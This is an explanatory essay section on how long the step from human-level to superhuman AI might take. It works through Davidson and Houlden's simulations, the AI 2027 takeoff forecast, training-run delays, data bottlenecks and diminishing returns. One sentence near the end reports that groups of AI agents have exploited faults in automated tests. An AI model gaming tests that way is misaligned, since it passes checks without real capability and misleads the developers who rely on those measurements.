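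## How long would the step from human-level to superhuman AI take?

The time the step takes is the amount AI has to improve after full automation to become superhuman, divided by how fast it improves. That amount can be measured in years of progress at the pace of the early 2020s. If AI needs four years of such progress, the step would take two years at twice that pace, which is roughly how fast METR found Anthropic's models improving in late 2026.

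Full automation could speed up progress further. Suppose computing power and better algorithms each supply half of progress, and automation makes only the algorithmic half ten times as fast. Overall progress is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 times as fast as before, and the gap of four years' worth of progress takes about nine months to cross. If the pace instead starts at double the old one and doubles again after each year's worth of progress, the four successive years' worth take six months, three months, six weeks and three weeks, for a total of about eleven months.

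So a large one-off jump in pace can close a short gap sooner than a modest start followed by continued acceleration, but over a longer gap acceleration is faster. A fifth year's worth of progress would take about eleven days if the pace kept doubling, but more than two months at a steady 5.5 times the old pace.

The four years are only an illustration, but a rough estimate gives a similar number. Forethought cites Greenblatt's guess that a million-fold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress at tenfold a year, might give a developer a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Each might also surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and the median one. If ability rises steadily with progress, surpassing the best expert by twice that gap would take about four years of progress at the same rate. Nobody can yet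 test this on AI above human level.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

Davidson and Houlden simulated how much progress AI would make in a year after full automation if the supply of chips stopped growing and nobody paused to study the results or check them for safety. In their scenario, a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers who think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour.

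Each run of the simulation drew four inputs at random:

| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in the pace of algorithmic progress at full automation | 2–32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of algorithms, in years of recent progress | 6–16 | 11 |
| Times the pace doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles | 0.15–0.6 | 0.3 |

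Estimates of the initial jump came mostly from asking AI researchers. Five of them guessed that this much labour would make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a typical answer of 5. If algorithms account for half of progress, the typical answer means a tenfold jump in algorithmic progress. When the same researchers considered each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied a 28-fold jump.

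Davidson and Houlden also used a simple growth model, in which labour and computing power matter equally, to calculate the jump. Thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by only 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Making every researcher think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together these give a 15-fold jump. They chose a lower central estimate of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easier improvements.

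They started with an estimate of r of 1.4 for image recognition, raised it to 4 to allow for smarter AI and better post-training, then cut it to 1.2 to allow for fixed hardware and for ideas being harder to find by 2030. The result is close to the starting estimate, but it depends on five adjustments, most of them judgements.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the limits by assuming that training the first fully automated researchers takes 10²⁸ calculations, about 10,000 times as many as a person's brain performs in a lifetime of learning.

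They estimated how far AI could go beyond human efficiency by multiplying guesses about the gains from overcoming various shortcomings of human learning. For example, better teaching material might bring a 3- to 300-fold gain, and escaping the physical constraints on brains a 3- to 100-fold gain. The low guesses multiply to about 10⁴ and the high ones to about 10¹⁴. They reduced the high figure to 10¹⁰ because it seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap. One reason they give for doubt is that the largest measured gain they know of is about a hundredfold over three years.

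The simulations gave these results:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% of runs | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

Algorithms supplied only half of earlier progress, but they supply all of the progress here. To produce three years of overall progress in one year, they therefore have to improve six times as fast as before. Growth in the chip supply would add to the overall progress.

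The 57% is close to the share of runs in which r starts above 1, but they are different quantities. With the other inputs at their middle values and no nearby limits on progress, a 12-fold initial jump gives three years of progress in one year even at r = 0.8, while a twofold jump falls short even at r = 1.2. The result therefore depends heavily on the size of the jump, and the evidence for that size is mainly the opinions of a few researchers.

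Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The share of runs with at least three years of progress in one year barely changed, at 59%, but the share with at least ten years rose to 32%. They attribute the rise to the more generous values they used here for r and for the distance to the limits. They do not expect progress over a whole year to be 30 times as fast as before in either version, unless someone finds a fundamentally new approach to AI.

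### The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario, first estimates how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI or more computing power. It then divides that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

Their starting point is a superhuman coder, which does all the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research, so this milestone corresponds most closely to full automation. A superintelligent AI researcher has a lead over the best human researcher that is twice as large as that person's lead over the median researcher at a leading company. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

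| Step | Time for people alone | AI's speed-up, start to end | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

The last column is based on the assumption that the speed-up rises by a steady percentage along the way. In their simulations, Kokotajlo and Lifland drew the human times from wide ranges and got a median of about a year for all three steps. The median dates for the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence are nine months apart.

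A speed-up of 2,000 compares AI with people working on the same problems, not with today's pace of research. By that stage, the problems would be so hard that people would need about a century to solve them.

The estimate of four years for the first step combines several possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very nearly one. They gave a 25% chance that it would lack only skills that developers could train without extra computing power, which might take people two years. Otherwise the missing skills would need much more computing power or a scientific advance, and either might take about five years. They based the five-year figure on how quickly researchers had overcome similar obstacles, such as those between the game-playing systems AlphaGo and EfficientZero.

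The speed-ups are also judgements. A superhuman coder might write code 100 times as fast, but people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret them, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that algorithmic progress would be only five times as fast. The 25-fold figure for a superhuman researcher relies mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a median estimate of 0.55 years for the first step, nearly twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3.

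The later steps are far more uncertain. For the last one, the 80% interval for people working without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years. A million years of human work would take 500 years even at 2,000 times the speed. This is why the forecast puts superintelligence in April 2028 but has an 80% interval that extends beyond 2100. The median of about a year is therefore a very uncertain best guess.

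In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast relied heavily on intuition because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced it that month. The new model's date for fully automated coding was three to five years later than the old model's, largely because it included less help from AI before that point. The group has since moved its dates earlier again. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of an explosion faster than the *AI 2027* median at about 20%, so the one-year takeoff in *AI 2027* is near the fast end of their range.

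### How much would training runs slow things down?

A better algorithm doesn't always improve the AI systems already doing research, because a developer may first have to train a new model. If each training run takes three months, a nine-month step from human-level to superhuman AI leaves time for only three full-length runs in a row, however quickly AI comes up with ideas.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would delay progress. In its central case without retraining, the pace of progress doubles with about every five doublings of algorithmic efficiency. With retraining, the developer must also halve the length of training runs to double the pace. One more doubling of efficiency makes this possible, because the developer can then train an equally capable model with half the computing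 power.

The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The fastest scenarios slow down most. If the pace would have doubled with every doubling of efficiency, it would now take two doublings.

This estimate assumes that training runs have already become shorter by the time AI research is fully automated. If automation arrives suddenly, the delay is much longer. Forethought simulated a case in which algorithms at first doubled in efficiency about every month. If every improvement took effect immediately, capability reached infinity in the equations after about 5 months. Reaching that point took 10 months if the first training run lasted 30 days, and 16 months if it lasted 100 days.

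Improving AI between training runs could avoid part of this delay, but Ord doubts that this alone could sustain an intelligence explosion. An AI agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but if the underlying model stays the same, it will probably run out of useful changes soon. A new pretraining method takes months to try, and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades to develop.

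When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulations, the results hardly changed. They optimistically assumed that training runs get shorter as progress speeds up. Training time therefore makes a gap of a few weeks or months much less likely, but has little effect on whether the gap lasts one year or three.

### Skills that AI can't learn inside a data centre

AI could become superhuman at AI research and still be worse than people at many other jobs. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence, because its higher scores would not carry over to the real world. If so, AI would become superhuman in other fields as companies used it there and collected data on the results.

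Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that AI researchers would look for a learning algorithm that needs far less data. The algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either chess or Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Similarly, the transformer was designed to process text but also works for images, sound and controlling robots. An algorithm that learns efficiently from digital tasks might therefore learn practical jobs efficiently too.

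AI would still need some data about each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share such records because their private knowledge often keeps them ahead of competitors. Forethought expects competition to overcome much of this reluctance, and guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion.

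This reply is more convincing for human-level skill than for superhuman skill. AI can learn existing medical practice from records of what doctors do, but no records exist of treatments that nobody has tried. If a treatment's effects take five years to appear, AI has to wait that long to observe them, unless it can simulate the human body accurately enough.

Genewein and colleagues doubt that an AI trained only on knowledge from before Newton could work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. If today's AI can recombine human concepts but not form new ones, its progress may slow to the pace of real experiments. They present this as a hypothesis, and note that a large group of AIs might become superhuman even if no single one did.

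A lack of suitable training data could also slow AI research itself. Developers currently improve their data by selecting the best human work or paying experts to produce more. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples than any that exist. AI also learned existing research methods from millions of human explanations and pieces of code, and a new method won't have that much material when it first appears.

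Forethought expects these problems to slow every stage of progress by about the same proportion. If the first stage would have taken four months and the next one month, they might take six months and six weeks instead. Progress would still accelerate, and Forethought would be surprised if the intelligence explosion took more than twice as long. But if good examples become harder to create as AI moves further beyond human ability, each stage would be slowed by a larger proportion than the last, and progress could stop accelerating.

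### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Four years of growth in effective compute may also add less capability above human level than it did below. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability.

Suppose the gap consists of four equal steps in ability, and each takes twice as much progress as the one before. If the first takes one year's worth of progress at the old pace, the whole gap takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 years' worth, rather than the four it would take if every step needed the same amount. At a constant 5.5 times the old pace, AI would cross the gap in about two years and nine months, rather than nine months. If the pace started at double the old one and doubled again after each year's worth of progress, crossing the gap would take only about twelve months. A pace that keeps rising would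 therefore matter most if superhuman ability is much further away than people expect.

Progress could also stop before AI is superhuman. Ord lists several possible limits, including the best performance neural networks can reach on a given amount of hardware, a lack of training data, and weaknesses in the AI that starts the process. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system. An intelligence explosion could therefore end well below the theoretical limit of intelligence.

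Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI would stall near human level, because developers could run so many copies of it. They cite Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers in about 15 months, or within hours by moving chips from other work. Even if research labour grew this quickly, the AI researchers would still need computing power for their experiments.

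Developers also need to know whether a new system is better than the last. Genewein and colleagues point out that tests designed by people may fail to measure general ability above human level, and that groups of AI agents have already exploited faults in automated tests. If AI learns to pass such tests without becoming more capable, research could slow or go in the wrong direction.

### A shorter gap without endless acceleration

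AI labour can shorten the step from human-level to superhuman AI under much weaker conditions than those needed for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Continued acceleration requires r to be above 1, whereas the step gets shorter if the pace of progress rises at full automation and stays high until AI is superhuman.

The table applies Davidson and Houlden's equations to a gap worth four years of progress. Algorithms supplied half of that progress, so algorithms alone would take eight years to close the gap at their old pace. If that pace jumped eightfold and then stayed constant, they would take one year. The table assumes that nobody adds chips and that r stays the same.

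| r | Time to cross the gap | Algorithmic progress at the end, compared with the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 12 years | 0.2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.5 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 1 year | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 7 months | 24 times |
| 2 | 4 months | About 220 times |

At r = 0.8, progress slows from the start, but AI still crosses the gap in two and a half years instead of four, with no new chips. If r were below about 0.74, crossing the gap would take more than four years. Ho and Whitfill estimate that r is 0.63 for language models, after deducting for fixed hardware.

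In practice, companies would probably keep buying chips. If additional computing power kept supplying its half of progress at the old rate, crossing the gap would take just under three years at r = 0.63. This estimate leaves out any extra research the new chips make possible, so the true time would probably be shorter. But if the initial jump were only twofold, the same calculation gives about four and a half years, and AI labour would not have shortened the crossing.

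Davidson now expects full automation to bring a two- to threefold speed-up, even without further acceleration. At that pace, a gap that would otherwise take four years to close would take between 16 months and two years.

Ord describes how AI progress might accelerate only for a while. As AI takes over more of the research, each round of improvement takes less time, so the growth rate rises. Once AI does all the work and the rounds can't get any shorter, growth may continue at a fast but constant rate, and eventually slow as AI approaches a ceiling. People who see the growth rate rise every year during the first stage might wrongly conclude that it will keep rising.

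Ord adds that AI research could become dangerously fast even if it didn't keep accelerating. If it went ten times as fast as people could manage alone, companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability.
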